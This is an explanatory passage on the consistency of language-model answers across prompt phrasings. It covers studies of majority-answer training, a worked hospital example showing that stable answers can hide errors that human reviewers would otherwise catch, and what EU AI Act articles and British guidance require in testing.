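Developers can also train a model to give the same answer under different prompts. Hejabi and colleagues took the majority answer across several prompt formats and trained the model to give that answer under all of them, without checking whether it was correct. On 11 datasets, this raised a small Qwen model's average pairwise agreement by 11.6 percentage points and its average F1 score by 8.9 points.

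Training on the majority answer improved results on average, but not on every task. On two language tasks where the original model was weak, agreement rose slightly while the F1 score fell, from 42.4 to 41.7 on one and from 11.5 to 10.0 on the other.

Sadrieh found an example of the same problem. A different training method greatly reduced how much answers varied between phrasings, and Sadrieh examined six questions on which a conventionally trained model was especially unstable. The new model gave the same answer under every phrasing on four of them, but one of those answers was wrong. On that question, comparing phrasings would have warned a user of the conventional model but not a user of the new one.

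Training a model to give stable answers could make a hospital's decisions worse even if the model becomes more accurate. Suppose training makes the model stable on all 200 previously unstable patients and right on 130 of them instead of 120. Single-pass accuracy rises from 88% to 89%, but stable errors rise from 40 to 110, and the hospital no longer refers any patients to a reviewer. When it referred the unstable cases to a reviewer who was right 90% of the time, 94% of its decisions were correct.

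Training would be worthwhile if it corrected enough of the errors or if no reviewer were available. To judge this, the hospital would have to compare the whole process, including referrals, before and after training. Hejabi and colleagues did not evaluate abstention, so their results cannot be used to determine whether training would be worthwhile.

### What European and British rules require

Yorke also analysed 37 British and European documents on using AI in public services. The EU's AI Act places most testing duties on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system or puts it into service under their own name. A public hospital that builds a tool on a purchased model may therefore count as both the provider and the user.

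Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to test that high-risk systems perform consistently for their intended purpose, using measures and thresholds they set in advance. It does not specify how many times to repeat a prompt or how much disagreement is acceptable. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how it was measured. Article 14 covers human oversight, including the tendency to trust a machine too readily, and Article 26 requires organizations using these systems to give their reviewers suitable training and authority. For many high-risk uses, providers may assess their own compliance.

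Whether providers must examine consistency on individual cases is a matter of interpretation. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* argues that the accuracy rules in Article 15 already require them to examine performance for individuals. The technical standards that would specify how to do this were still unfinished when the paper appeared in February 2026.

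British guidance is more specific about repetition but mostly not binding. A guide from the country's audit offices recommends running the same prompt several times, and the government's testing framework recommends checking for inconsistent answers to similar prompts. Neither specifies how often the answers must agree. The framework's illustrative standard is that reviewers find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. If "acceptable" meant correct, the hospital in the example would meet that standard, since 88% of its predictions from a single run were correct. Yet 80 of its 120 errors were among 200 patients whom it could have identified by running the model again.
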